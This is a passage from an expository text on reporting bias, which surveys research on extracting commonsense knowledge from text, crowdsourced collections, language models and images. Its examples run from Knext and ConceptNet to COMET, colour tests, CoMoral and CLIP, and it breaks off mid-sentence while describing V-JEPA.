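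The bias has some advantages for a moral judge. Gordon and Van Durme point out that text frequencies can direct a system towards useful conclusions. For example, if it learns that John is a person, inferring that he probably has a job is more useful than inferring that he has skin cells. Warnings and accident reports also make rare dangers easier to learn about. Very few children touch a coin to a live plug, but when some did, newspapers explained the risk. Text may therefore be a good source for learning what can go wrong, even though it is a poor guide to frequency.

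## Ways to recover what text leaves unsaid

People seldom state the obvious, but it still affects their choice of words. Nobody needs to write that people have two legs, but anyone who complains that "both my legs hurt" takes it for granted. Some researchers have tried to infer everyday knowledge from such word choices. Others have looked for texts that state more of it or asked people to write it down.

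### Clues in ordinary sentences

Gordon and Van Durme describe several kinds of sentence that reveal what a writer takes for granted. The table shows four.

| Clue | Sentence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition (something the speaker assumes the listener accepts) | "Both my legs hurt." | People normally have two legs. |
| Disappointed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | A dropped glass often breaks. |
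| Implicit denial | "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches. |
| Unusual interval | "I hadn't slept in days." | People normally sleep at least once a day. |

The last three clues work because of reporting bias. People mention exceptions, and an exception can point to the rule it breaks. But some exceptions are less informative. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils are not always blue, but not what colour they usually are.

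Gordon's *Inferential Commonsense Knowledge from Text* describes a system that lacked this kind of knowledge. On the quiz show *Jeopardy*, where contestants phrase their answers as questions, IBM's Watson program had to name the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser. It answered "What is a leg?", but the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg. The head of the project explained that the computer had no way of knowing that a missing leg is odder than anything else.

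Gordon and Schubert (2011), in *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences*, built a program that turns sentences about disappointed expectations into if–then rules. It searches for eight sentence patterns containing phrases such as "but didn't" and "hoping to". It then strips out details, replaces names with general terms such as "a person", and rewrites the rest as a rule. If "but" marks a disappointed expectation, the program negates the second half of the sentence. For example, a sentence about a ship that ran out its guns but did not fire becomes a rule that if a ship runs out its guns, it may fire.

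This reversal would be a mistake for "he is very clever but eccentric", which contrasts a good quality with a bad one, so the program first checks a list of positive and negative words. Two judges rated 100 rules drawn from personal stories in blogs on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, and their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45. One good rule was that a person who texts a man may get a reply, while a bad one was that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations.

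These clues show writers' expectations, which may be false. From "she was poor but proud", the program derives the rule that a poor woman may not be proud. A moral judge that learned this rule would pick up a prejudice. The same method could supply useful facts, since a sentence such as "he touched the wire but didn't get a shock" implies the danger that the socket request leaves out.

In 2012, Gordon and Schubert's *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* applied the idea to how often things happen. If people remark that someone hasn't showered for days, showering probably happens at least daily. If they instead write "I took a shower last year", showering probably happens no more than a few times a decade. To allow for exaggerations such as "I hadn't slept in weeks", the program starts with the shortest interval and moves to the next longer one only if the longer one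 has at least two-thirds as many matches.

Two judges gave the program's estimates average ratings of 2.45 and 2.46, where 1 is again the best. They rated a baseline that always answered "daily" at 3.06 and 3.51. This is encouraging because reporting bias distorts frequency most. But the program also set aside many activities as irregular, and the judges thought about 30 of a sample of 100 of these could reasonably count as regular.

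Gordon and Van Durme describe research at Oregon State University that infers facts from what a text omits. If an article calls someone a Canadian and gives no birthplace, Canada is a sensible guess. General rules can fill other gaps. A later version of Knext, for example, uses the rule that nearly all members of a kind have the same body parts, so it no longer matters that people rarely mention spleens.

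Gordon and Van Durme see "no silver bullet" among these methods. Presuppositions are biased too, since people still write about a "plane that crashed" more often than a "plane that landed". Idioms also cause errors; Knext, for example, learned from "when pigs fly" that pigs may fly.

### Verb Physics

Verbs provide another kind of clue. "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler, although few people would write that. *VERB PHYSICS* (Forbes and Choi, 2017) used such implications to compare objects by size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed. For example, "x threw y" usually implies that x is bigger and heavier than y, and that y moves faster.

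This involves two puzzles. If a system knows what "threw" implies, it can work out that people are bigger than basketballs from the fact that people throw them. If it knows the sizes of people and basketballs, it can work out what "threw" implies. Forbes and Choi's system solves both puzzles together:

1. It creates a variable for each pair of objects and each use of a verb, in each of the five respects. The variable has three possible values: greater, smaller or about equal.
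2. It links an object pair to a verb if the two appear together in text more often than chance would predict. It also links similar verbs, similar objects, and related respects such as size and weight.
3. It fixes a small share of the variables using answers from crowdworkers.
4. It passes probabilities along the links until it has an estimate for every variable.

Most links make the judgements they connect more likely to agree. If the system assigned probability 1 to people being bigger than basketballs, that link alone would give "x threw y" a probability of 0.7 for "x is bigger", 0.2 for "smaller" and 0.1 for "about equal". A second link of the same kind, perhaps from people throwing stones, would square these numbers. Rescaled so that they add up to 1, they would give "bigger" a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.91.

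The researchers tested the system on 100 common verbs, divided into 813 patterns of use, and on 3,656 pairs of objects. They kept only items on which at least two of three crowdworkers agreed that a general relation held. Every method that learned from examples received 5% of the answers for the task it was tested on, and the full system also received some answers for the other task. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test items.

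| Method | What verbs imply | Comparing objects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random guess | 33 | 33 |
| Most common answer | 44 | 51 |
| Word vectors alone | 66 | 66 |
| Full system, 5% of the other task's answers | 65 | 66 |
| Full system, 20% of the other task's answers | 75 | 70 |

Word vectors are lists of numbers that reflect which words occur in similar contexts. They did much better than guessing, so they contain a good deal of physical knowledge. Joint inference improved on them only when people had supplied a fifth of the answers to the other task. The results support the idea that verbs carry physical knowledge, but ordinary text did not provide all of it.

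The system also had trouble with words with several meanings. Someone who catches a runner is faster than the runner, but someone who catches a baseball is slower than the ball. Metaphors cause a similar problem, because a government can "contain" a revolution without being physically larger than it.

### Books for small children

Another approach is to use texts whose writers can't assume that readers know much. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) tested this with 496 books for children aged one to six. Children that young may still be learning facts that adults take for granted, such as that rain is wet. The English Wikipedia, whose writers can assume more knowledge, contains more statements that fire is cold than that it is hot (238 against 173).

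The study searched for 4,245 basic properties, such as alligators being long and green. These appeared in the children's books about three times as often per sentence as in ordinary web text, and about five times as often per word. This is compatible with the earlier finding that parents mention purple carrots more than orange ones, because children's books can include obvious properties more often than other texts do and still mention unusual ones more.

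The researchers then trained BERT further on these books, which came to only two megabytes of text. To test it, they had it fill in missing words and scored each answer as 1 divided by the right word's position in its list of suggestions, so a right word in fourth place scored 0.25. The average score rose from 0.149 to 0.174 on basic properties, and by similar amounts on two other sets of statements. It fell slightly on sentences from ConceptNet, from 0.270 to 0.260, which the researchers attribute partly to the sentences' unnatural wording.

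Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains, because training on general web text lowered the score on three of the four tests. But the gains are modest, and children's books have their own distortions. Before training on children's books, BERT completed "Bears ___" with "Club" and fragments of words. Afterwards it completed the phrase with "bite", "eat" and "walk", but also with "sing", "dance" and "kiss".

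### Asking people to write it down

A more direct solution is to ask people for the knowledge they normally leave out. Lenat's Cyc employed specialists to supply it. By 2012 its free version contained about 239,000 concepts and two million facts, mostly about which things belong to which categories. The research version contained about five million. But by 2015 nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, so outsiders could not tell how much everyday knowledge it covered.

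Open Mind Common Sense, which the MIT Media Lab launched in 1999, collected sentences about everyday knowledge from volunteers on the internet. ConceptNet converts these sentences into a network of links, such as "an oven is used for cooking". In *ConceptNet*, Liu and Singh (2004) report that more than 14,000 people had contributed 700,000 sentences, from which the ConceptNet software produced 1.6 million assertions. The network later added material from dictionaries and other sources in many languages. Version 5 has about 34 million links but only about 2.2 million accompanying sentences, according to a description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets.

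The total can be misleading, because coverage of ordinary life remained thin. In 2015, Rzepka and Araki found only 90 entries about restaurants in the English version and none in the Japanese one. In ConceptNet 5.8, the page *en resturant*, a misspelling, lists waiters, a saltshaker, a credit card and the word "a" among the things found in a restaurant. A list like this contains many of the props in Schank's restaurant script, but not the reason a customer who has eaten must pay.

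In *Replacing Sensors with Text Occurrences for Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition*, Rzepka, Krawczyk and Araki (2015) could not find the physical properties of pizza in either Cyc or ConceptNet. They tried to fill such gaps by searching Japanese blogs for words such as "hot", "soft" or "sticky" directly before a noun. For 90 nouns, the results were 96% correct but covered only 43% of what they were looking for. On a longer list of 289 objects, many of them rare, coverage fell to 8%.

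Volunteers also have a reporting bias. Marcus and Davis observe in *AI's hardest problem?* that people asked for simple facts tend to offer curiosities, such as that the platypus lays eggs, and seldom think to write that dead things stay dead. Marcus and Davis also show that the links in ConceptNet can be vague. It linked "cook" both to "person" and to "satisfy hunger", so a program that combined the two might conclude that a cook is something to eat.

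Vague links are especially harmful in a chain of causes. Suppose a network contains the links "coin – metal", "metal – conducts electricity" and "electricity – shock". Each is reasonable, but together they don't specify that the coin must touch a live contact while someone holds it. Without those conditions, a system can't distinguish the socket at home from the one in the museum. Rzepka concluded in 2022 that graphs such as ConceptNet were "not too helpful" for working out causal chains, which is one reason he paid people to write whole stories.

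### ATOMIC and COMET

ATOMIC, which Sap and colleagues released in 2019, contains 877,000 entries that focus on the causes and effects of everyday events, such as "X goes to the store". Six of its nine types of entry concern the person who acts: their intention, what they needed to do first, how others would describe them, what happens to them, how they feel and what they want next. The other three cover what happens to other people, how they feel and what they want. A moral judge needs much of this information, which stories often leave out.

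No collection can list every event, so Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, trained a language model to write new entries. They started with GPT, an early model that had already learned from a large amount of text, and trained it on 710,000 of ATOMIC's entries. The model learned to predict the words of an entry from the event and the type of entry, and could then write entries for events that ATOMIC didn't contain.

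Crowdworkers accepted 77.5% of COMET's most likely completions, compared with 86.2% of the human-written entries in ATOMIC. A version trained on ConceptNet reached 91.7%. Some of this knowledge came from ordinary text. With ten completions per entry, crowdworkers accepted 56.5% of those from the full model and 49.5% of those from a version not trained on text first.

In 2019, COMET was much better at guessing motives than consequences, a weakness that matters for moral judgement and that the average doesn't show. Crowdworkers accepted 92% of its completions about how the person who acts would feel and 90% of those about what that person intended. They accepted only 53% of its completions about what would happen to that person, and 61% of those about what would happen to others. For ATOMIC's own entries, the figures for these two kinds of consequence were both about 84%.

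### Did these collections solve the problem?

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, the 2026 paper on captioned images, states in its review of earlier research that large common-sense collections "overcame" reporting bias in text, citing 2019 work by Bosselut, Sap and their colleagues. This claim has some merit. ATOMIC shows that people will write down hundreds of thousands of unstated facts if asked the right questions, and COMET shows that a model can extend them to new events.

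But the claim is too strong. Bosselut and colleagues concluded only that models like theirs could soon be a plausible alternative to extracting knowledge from text. Three years later, *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* still listed COMET among the systems that typically struggle with reporting bias, because its underlying language model had learned from biased text. Extra training on common-sense questions made almost no difference to Delphi once it had learned from the full Norm Bank.

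ATOMIC also lacks frequencies, so an entry can record that a person who eats red meat gets fat, but not how often this happens. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme had suggested asking people to estimate how common each extracted fact is in the real world. Without such estimates, a list of reasons why a man might carry a screaming child out of a supermarket would not show that the child is more likely to be tired than kidnapped.

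## What language models trained on text know about everyday life

Gordon and Van Durme counted what text contains, but a system may learn more from text than such counts show. A neural network that predicts words can learn from thousands of clues such as "both my legs hurt" without anyone listing them, but it can also absorb reporting bias. In early tests, models often repeated the distortions in their training text. Later models do much better, but developers now train them on more than text, so it is harder to tell where their knowledge came from.

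### Common events and rare ones

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's experiments with language models instead of word counts. They tested what the models knew about how often people do things, what happens as a result, and what objects are like. The models included BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which led the field in 2020 but are very small by current standards.

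For actions, they used US statistics to estimate how often a person breathes, eats, gets arrested and so on in a lifetime. They compared these frequencies with the scores each model gave to different verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___", using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The models matched the real frequencies less closely than simple word counts did. Word counts had a divergence of 2.94, compared with 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

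The averages don't show the difference between common and rare events. The models were more accurate than the counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate for breathing and thinking. A count is zero for any action that never appears in the phrase the program searches for, whereas a network gives every action at least a small score because it can generalise from similar words and contexts. This helps with common actions that people seldom mention.

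Despite this ability, the models still reproduced exaggerations in their text. They gave dying an even larger share than it had in the word counts. BERT's top completion for "The person is ___" was "killed", followed by "married". Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overrated dying because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on the web, overrated newsworthy events such as arrests and murders.

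This test may understate what the models learned. A model's score for a word reflects how likely a writer is to put it next, and few writers follow "The person is" with "breathing". Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores aren't frequencies, but point out that researchers often use them to judge how plausible something is.

The results for outcomes were also mixed. Given "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," one model continued with water running in a steady stream, a small version of GPT-2 with a fire breaking out, and a larger version with the man's blood spraying everywhere. Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models could choose between two possible causes or effects of an event. The best model chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common answer.

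They tried to improve on this with disappointed expectations, the clue that Gordon and Schubert had used to extract rules. If "she found a bug in her cereal, yet surprisingly she did not lose her appetite" sounds natural, then finding a bug probably does put people off their food. Adding such sentences lowered the scores of four of the five models. One reason was that the models gave too little weight to the word "not". They could give a high plausibility score to a sentence saying that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. That sentence is implausible because, although onions are associated with watering eyes, nobody expects a cook's eyes to water when he has no onions.

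### The colour of bananas

Shwartz and Choi also tested colours, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia sentences, in which the usual colour for a banana was green. A model could therefore score well by reproducing the bias. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoided this problem by asking crowdworkers how often 521 familiar objects come in each of 11 colours.

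They first measured how often text gives an object's colour at all:

share with a colour = 100 × (mentions directly after a colour word) / (all mentions of the object)

The share was 5.6% for objects with one typical colour (such as carrots), 9.7% for those with a few (such as apples), and 20.3% for those that come in any colour (such as shirts). This is direct evidence of reporting bias, since people mentioned colours least often when readers could already guess them. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

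Paik and colleagues then tested 14 text-only models, including versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. On average, the models' answers correlated more closely with the text counts (about 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match) than with people's ratings (0.40 to 0.43). For objects with one typical colour, the best model was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 43.9% for choosing the colour that most often appears before the object's name. The researchers concluded that training on text alone limits how well a model can understand language.

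A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to much larger models, also trained on text alone. The table shows results for objects with one typical colour. Each model saw five worked examples first.

| Method | Adjustable values | Correct colour (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word counts | – | 43.9 |
| GPT-3, smallest version | about 350 million | 19.7 |
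| GPT-3, largest version | about 175 billion | 82.3 |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53.0 |
| PaLM, middle version | 62 billion | 73.2 |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 80.8 |

Across all 521 objects, the correlation between PaLM's answers and people's ratings rose from 0.53 in the smallest version to 0.66 in the largest. Its correlation with the text counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60, so the larger models were not just copying the text more faithfully. Liu and colleagues analysed ten of the remaining errors and considered only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake.

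For colours at least, the text contained enough information, but the earlier models had failed to extract it. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may remember longer passages that state the usual colour, which a count of two- and three-word phrases would miss. They suggest the models may also have learned that a phrase such as "most bananas" calls for a typical colour, whereas people mention unusual colours in other kinds of sentence.

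But colour is easy to learn from text, because a few sentences stating that bananas are yellow may be enough. How often things happen is harder to learn, because no single sentence can correct the impression that a man carrying a screaming child is probably a kidnapper. The colour test doesn't show whether larger models have overcome that kind of bias.

### Can a system learn meaning from words alone?

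The octopus in both titles comes from an argument that no amount of text would be enough. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, meaning the marks and sounds of language, from meaning itself, which links those forms to something outside language. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things people intend to communicate, and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intention. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. A system trained only to predict text is given members of E but never members of I, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn which expressions go with which intentions.

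Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise. When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer.

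When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give practical advice. This doesn't settle what training on form could achieve in principle, but it casts doubt on one step of the argument. Bender and Koller argue that more text wouldn't help because people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. A network that generalises doesn't need to memorise each reply separately. In a small example from the colour results, the largest models often chose the right colour when the most common phrase in books pointed to a wrong one.

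Other replies question how much a lack of experience matters. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that experts disagree about the role, even in human language, of grounding, the connection between words and experience of the world. A lack of grounding therefore doesn't by itself rule out language models as models of the mind, and researchers have to check whether the models do badly on the concepts for which grounding should matter most. *Language writ large* accepts that the models have no grounding in the senses or in movement, but suggests that regularities in human language that show up only at a very large scale may explain some of their apparent understanding.

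People who are blind from birth understand and use colour concepts much as sighted people do. This shows that people can learn a lot about colour without seeing it, but it does not show that text is enough, because blind people can touch a banana, taste it and ask someone whether it is ripe.

Bender and Koller also limit their conclusion. They accept that text-only models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, and that a system could learn some actual meaning from text paired with photographs or with labels that show how sentences relate. A moral judge may not need more than this to handle the socket request. If it reliably predicts that a coin in a live socket can kill a child, it can give the right warning even if it doesn't understand the word "coin" in their sense. Their argument matters more for new situations, such as the disconnected museum exhibit, where a system can't rely on what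 people have said about similar cases.

### How close newer models come to people

Tests of common sense usually have an answer key, but people may disagree with it. Nguyen and colleagues, whose measure of shared common sense was described earlier, cite an audit in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the answers. A near-perfect score can therefore partly reflect agreement with the test's designers.

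Nguyen and colleagues gave 35 models, including GPT-5, the same two-question survey they gave people, so they didn't need an answer key. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and ranked above 64.5% of the people, while Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third. Within model families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a score 8.6 percentage points higher.

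These results don't show that most of the models lack basic knowledge. Claude 3 Opus lost points for disagreeing that "Eighty percent of success is showing up." But it correctly predicted that most people would agree, which showed that it had the relevant knowledge about other people. A model's own answer differed from its prediction for about 10% of statements, mostly sayings. Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier.

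Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested the kind of knowledge that should depend most on experience. They compared how people and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini) rated about 4,442 words. The ratings covered general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, and how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body.

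For each feature and model, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The last column shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons | Model as close as another person |
|---|---:|---:|
| General | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

All six successes for senses and movement came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on movement partly because people describe it less often. For example, few people write about how they use their torso to pick a flower.

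It is less clear how much this gap matters for moral judgement. A judge doesn't need to rate how strongly people experience "socket" through their hands to know that a shock can kill. Bodily knowledge may matter more in other cases, such as deciding whether a shove was playful or a grip was tight enough to hurt. Xu and colleagues did not test such judgements, and the four models they studied are now old.

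### Why few tests isolate text

GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM had not. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely linked to sight. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu, Peng and colleagues reported how well the models' ratings of how easy things are to picture correlated with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

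Training on images may explain some of this, but the models differ in other ways, and their developers have published few details. GPT-4 also improved on movements of the feet and legs, from 0.38 to 0.58, and images may explain that gain less well. Xu and colleagues describe the effect of image training as hard to isolate.

Human feedback further complicates the comparison, because even GPT-3.5, the text-only model, had been trained on it. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they favour ones that make sense, so the ratings can teach a model things its original text left out. They can also teach it to express what it had already learned.

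The text available for training has also changed, and now includes public collections of common-sense knowledge such as ATOMIC and ConceptNet, as well as research papers that list facts people rarely state. A newer model may have learned from a paper about reporting bias that people breathe more often than they murder.

For these reasons, a current model's success can't show that ordinary text was enough. Its failures are a little more informative, because they occur despite the extra training. But a model may also fail because it doesn't use knowledge it has.

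### Having knowledge and using it

In a practical sense, a model has a piece of knowledge if a suitable prompt reliably brings it out, and uses that knowledge if it also applies it when nothing in the prompt points to it. The gap between having and using knowledge can be large. In the colour test, the largest version of PaLM chose the right colour for 53.0% of one-colour objects without any examples, and for 80.8% when given five.

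Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern with sensory knowledge. Before extra training, GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images, rated how visual things are, and its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. After it was trained on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words, its correlation with people rose above 0.8 for 7 of 11 senses and body parts. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ones. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model what thousands of things look and feel like. It probably already had much of this information and learned how to turn it into ratings.

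However, what the model learned in one format carried over poorly to another. When Wu and colleagues trained it on sensory questions and answers instead, its ratings did not improve for 5 of the 11 features. A person who had learned from questions that shouting involves the mouth could also use that fact when giving ratings.

Leading models from 2026 also show a gap between having knowledge and using it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". In one task, the models had to list whatever came to mind for each word. The researchers sorted the responses into categories, such as emotions, social situations and word associations, and compared the mix for each word with the mix in people's responses. The highest correlation between models and people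 was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states.

In the other task, the models rated how strongly words relate to things such as emotion, morality and touch. The best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better at rating but not reliably better at listing. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover this knowledge when asked about it but don't draw on it as people do when they respond freely. Some of the gap in listing may come from translation, because the people in that experiment had responded to German words. But a second experiment, with different words and categories, gave a similar result, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

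### Moonlight at the new moon

*Common Sense vs. Morality* (Purkayastha, Kushare and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoMoral, a set of 802 short moral dilemmas that each contain an everyday impossibility, such as moonlight on the night of a new moon, when the moon isn't visible. The moonlight story ends with a moral question, and a system that answers it without pointing out the error has accepted a situation that could not have happened.

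The researchers wrote 88 impossibilities by hand and used a large Llama model to turn each into ten stories. The impossibility concerned the narrator in half of the stories and someone else in the rest. Two people then rated the 880 stories and removed the weaker ones.

Ten small models answered the questions under two sets of instructions. One asked only for a short answer, and the other also asked the model to point out any logical contradictions. Another model checked whether each answer mentioned the impossibility. The table shows the percentage of answers that did for five of the models.

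| Model | Asked only for an answer | Also asked to look for contradictions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B | 26.1 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3B | 19.4 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 4B | 10.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 13.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1B | 1.6 | 18.4 |

Llama 8B clearly had most of the relevant knowledge, since one extra sentence in the instructions more than tripled its score. Gemma 1B may have lacked much of it, because it missed most of the impossibilities even when told to look for them.

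This matters for the socket request because people making such a request don't add "please check whether this could electrocute anyone". A system that recalls the danger of electricity only when a question mentions danger would pass a test of electrical knowledge and still approve the request, even if its training text contained more facts.

A model that doesn't mention an impossibility may still have detected it. The instructions asked for a short answer, and a cooperative listener often ignores a slip in a story to answer the question at the end. Purkayastha and colleagues give no scores for people, who might also have answered many of the questions without comment. They also included no dilemmas without contradictions, so the results don't show how often the second instruction would lead a model to report contradictions that aren't there.

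Some of the impossibilities are debatable. The list includes snow, floods and glaciers in deserts, but snow falls in the Sahara, flash floods are common in dry regions, and much of Antarctica is a desert under ice. It also includes a teetotaller who drinks alcohol and someone who eats during a fast, but people break such commitments, and the lapse may be what makes the situation a moral dilemma. A model that treats such a situation as a dilemma has not necessarily failed to use common sense.

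Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that training in safety and values may have overridden the models' common sense. But they tested only models that had already received instruction training, so they could not compare performance before and after it. All ten models were also small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to leading models. The listing experiment suggests that leading models don't always use the knowledge they have either, but it involved single words rather than dilemmas.

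The models missed more impossibilities about the narrator than about other characters. Without the hint, Llama 8B mentioned 22.0% of those about the narrator and 30.1% of those about other characters. With the hint, the gap shrank, with scores of 83.1% and 86.8%. All ten models showed this pattern, although the figures contain some errors. An overall score should fall between the scores for the two kinds of story, but Qwen 7B's overall score without the hint is 13.5%, higher than both of its parts (5.7% and 7.8%). Since these parts add up to 13.5, they may be shares of all the stories instead of shares of each kind. Llama 1B's overall score with the hint is slightly lower than both of its parts.

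The researchers suggest that models treat narrators as reliable because narrators in their training text rarely contradict themselves. Alternatively, chatbots may learn not to correct users about their own lives, and treat first-person stories the same way because they look like messages from the user. Either habit could distort models' verdicts on first-person accounts of disputes, like those on r/AmITheAsshole.

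## What images and video add, and what captions leave out

A snapshot of a friend eating a banana shows that the banana is yellow and that the friend has two legs, although a writer would mention neither. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example with two photographs that both show something yellow. People described a Vespa scooter in one as yellow, but didn't describe the bananas in the other that way, because bananas are usually yellow.

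Images and video avoid much of the reporting bias in text because a camera records the background as well as the subject the photographer chose. A photograph of a street festival may show a hundred people with two legs each, even if the photographer cared only about the band.

A photograph is a grid of coloured dots and contains no explicit statement that people usually have two legs. Researchers have tried three main ways to extract such general knowledge: measuring where labelled objects are, matching pictures with captions, and predicting the missing parts of videos.

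### Measuring where things are

Yatskar, Ordonez and Farhadi (2016), in *Stating the Obvious*, started with COCO, a collection of 300,000 images in which people had outlined 80 kinds of object and written captions. Their program works in three steps:

1. Find spatial relations. The program compares the outlines of each pair of objects. If a dog's outline lies entirely inside a bed's, it records that the bed "holds" the dog. It has similar rules for objects that touch, overlap or sit beside each other.
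2. Link the relations to captions. When a knife is on a cake, for example, the captions often mention someone cutting the cake.
3. Generalise. The program replaces objects with broader categories from WordNet, a database that sorts words by meaning. This produces statements such as "a bowl holds edible fruit".

The program ranks each spatial relation by how much more often it occurs than chance would predict:

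score = log( p[r(a, b)] / (p[r] × p[(a, b)]) )

Here p[r(a, b)] is how often objects a and b appear in relation r, p[r] is how often any two objects appear in that relation, and p[(a, b)] is how often a and b appear together. Suppose "holds" applies to 5% of all pairs of objects, but to 40% of pairs of a bed and a dog. The relation is then eight times as common for a bed and a dog as for pairs overall, so its score is log 8, or about 2.1.

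The first two steps produced about 16,000 statements. Crowdworkers graded their quality, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. The top fifth of the spatial relations scored above 0.63, compared with 0.225 for relations chosen at random. Only 4 of the top 100 appeared among the location facts in ConceptNet. This suggests that pictures can supply facts that people seldom think to write down.

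The third step yielded 200 general statements, which cover more than 400,000 facts about objects outside the original 80 kinds. The crowdworkers rated the general statements but not each fact that follows from them, so some of those facts may be wrong. Edible fruit includes watermelons, for instance, and many bowls are too small for one.

Outlines are also a crude guide to what is happening. One of the program's top results is that people hold ties, because a tie's outline lies inside its wearer's. Captions can correct some of these errors but introduce others. From pictures of cats touching teddy bears, the program inferred that the cats were stuffed. Its information about activities, such as cutting a cake, also comes from the captions, so it depends on what people chose to write. The method also needs people to outline every object first, and COCO's 80 kinds of object include neither coins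 nor electric sockets.

### Matching pictures with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, did not need outlines because they used pictures that already had text attached. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, searching for 500,000 words and phrases to cover as many subjects as possible. They trained a model called CLIP on these pairs.

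CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar than the lists for mismatched pairs. The model sees 32,768 pairs at a time, which gives it more than a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are right. For image i, it assigns caption j the probability

P(caption j | image i) = exp(a·sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a·sᵢₖ)

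where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two lists and a is a scaling factor that the model also learns. Training raises the probability of the right caption for each image and of the right image for each caption.

Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption. This was much slower than training it to match captions with images, because people write very different things about similar pictures. Matching only requires the model to recognise which text belongs with which image.

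CLIP labels a new picture by comparing it with the names of the possible categories and selecting the closest match. In tests on more than 30 existing datasets, it was often competitive with models trained specifically for each task. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, it was as accurate as a well-known earlier network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network was trained on.

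The method works well for knowledge that the model can assemble from parts. Few captions mention yellow bananas, but many mention yellow things and many mention bananas. Yellow looks much the same on a scooter as on a fruit, so the model can combine what it learns about the colour with what it learns about bananas. Paik and colleagues found that early text-only models did poorly on their colour test and that models trained with images did better.

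Training a model to match images with captions works less well for teaching details that the model can ignore. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog in a kitchen, the words "cat", "dog" and "kitchen" may be enough to pick out its caption. The model then gains little from learning which animal is on the left, even if the caption mentions it.

Counting is also difficult to learn from captions, because people tend to write "many" or "a group of" instead of giving a number. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) describes an attempt to improve counting with extra training on captions that state the right number. Such captions were scarce, especially for numbers above six, and many of the accurate ones for larger numbers were for simple drawings of objects, not photographs of real scenes.

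### Predicting the missing parts of videos

A model can also learn from video without any text. V-JEPA, developed at Meta, trains on videos with some regions masked. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and another, the predictor, uses these to predict the lists for the hidden parts. Training reduces the difference between prediction and target:

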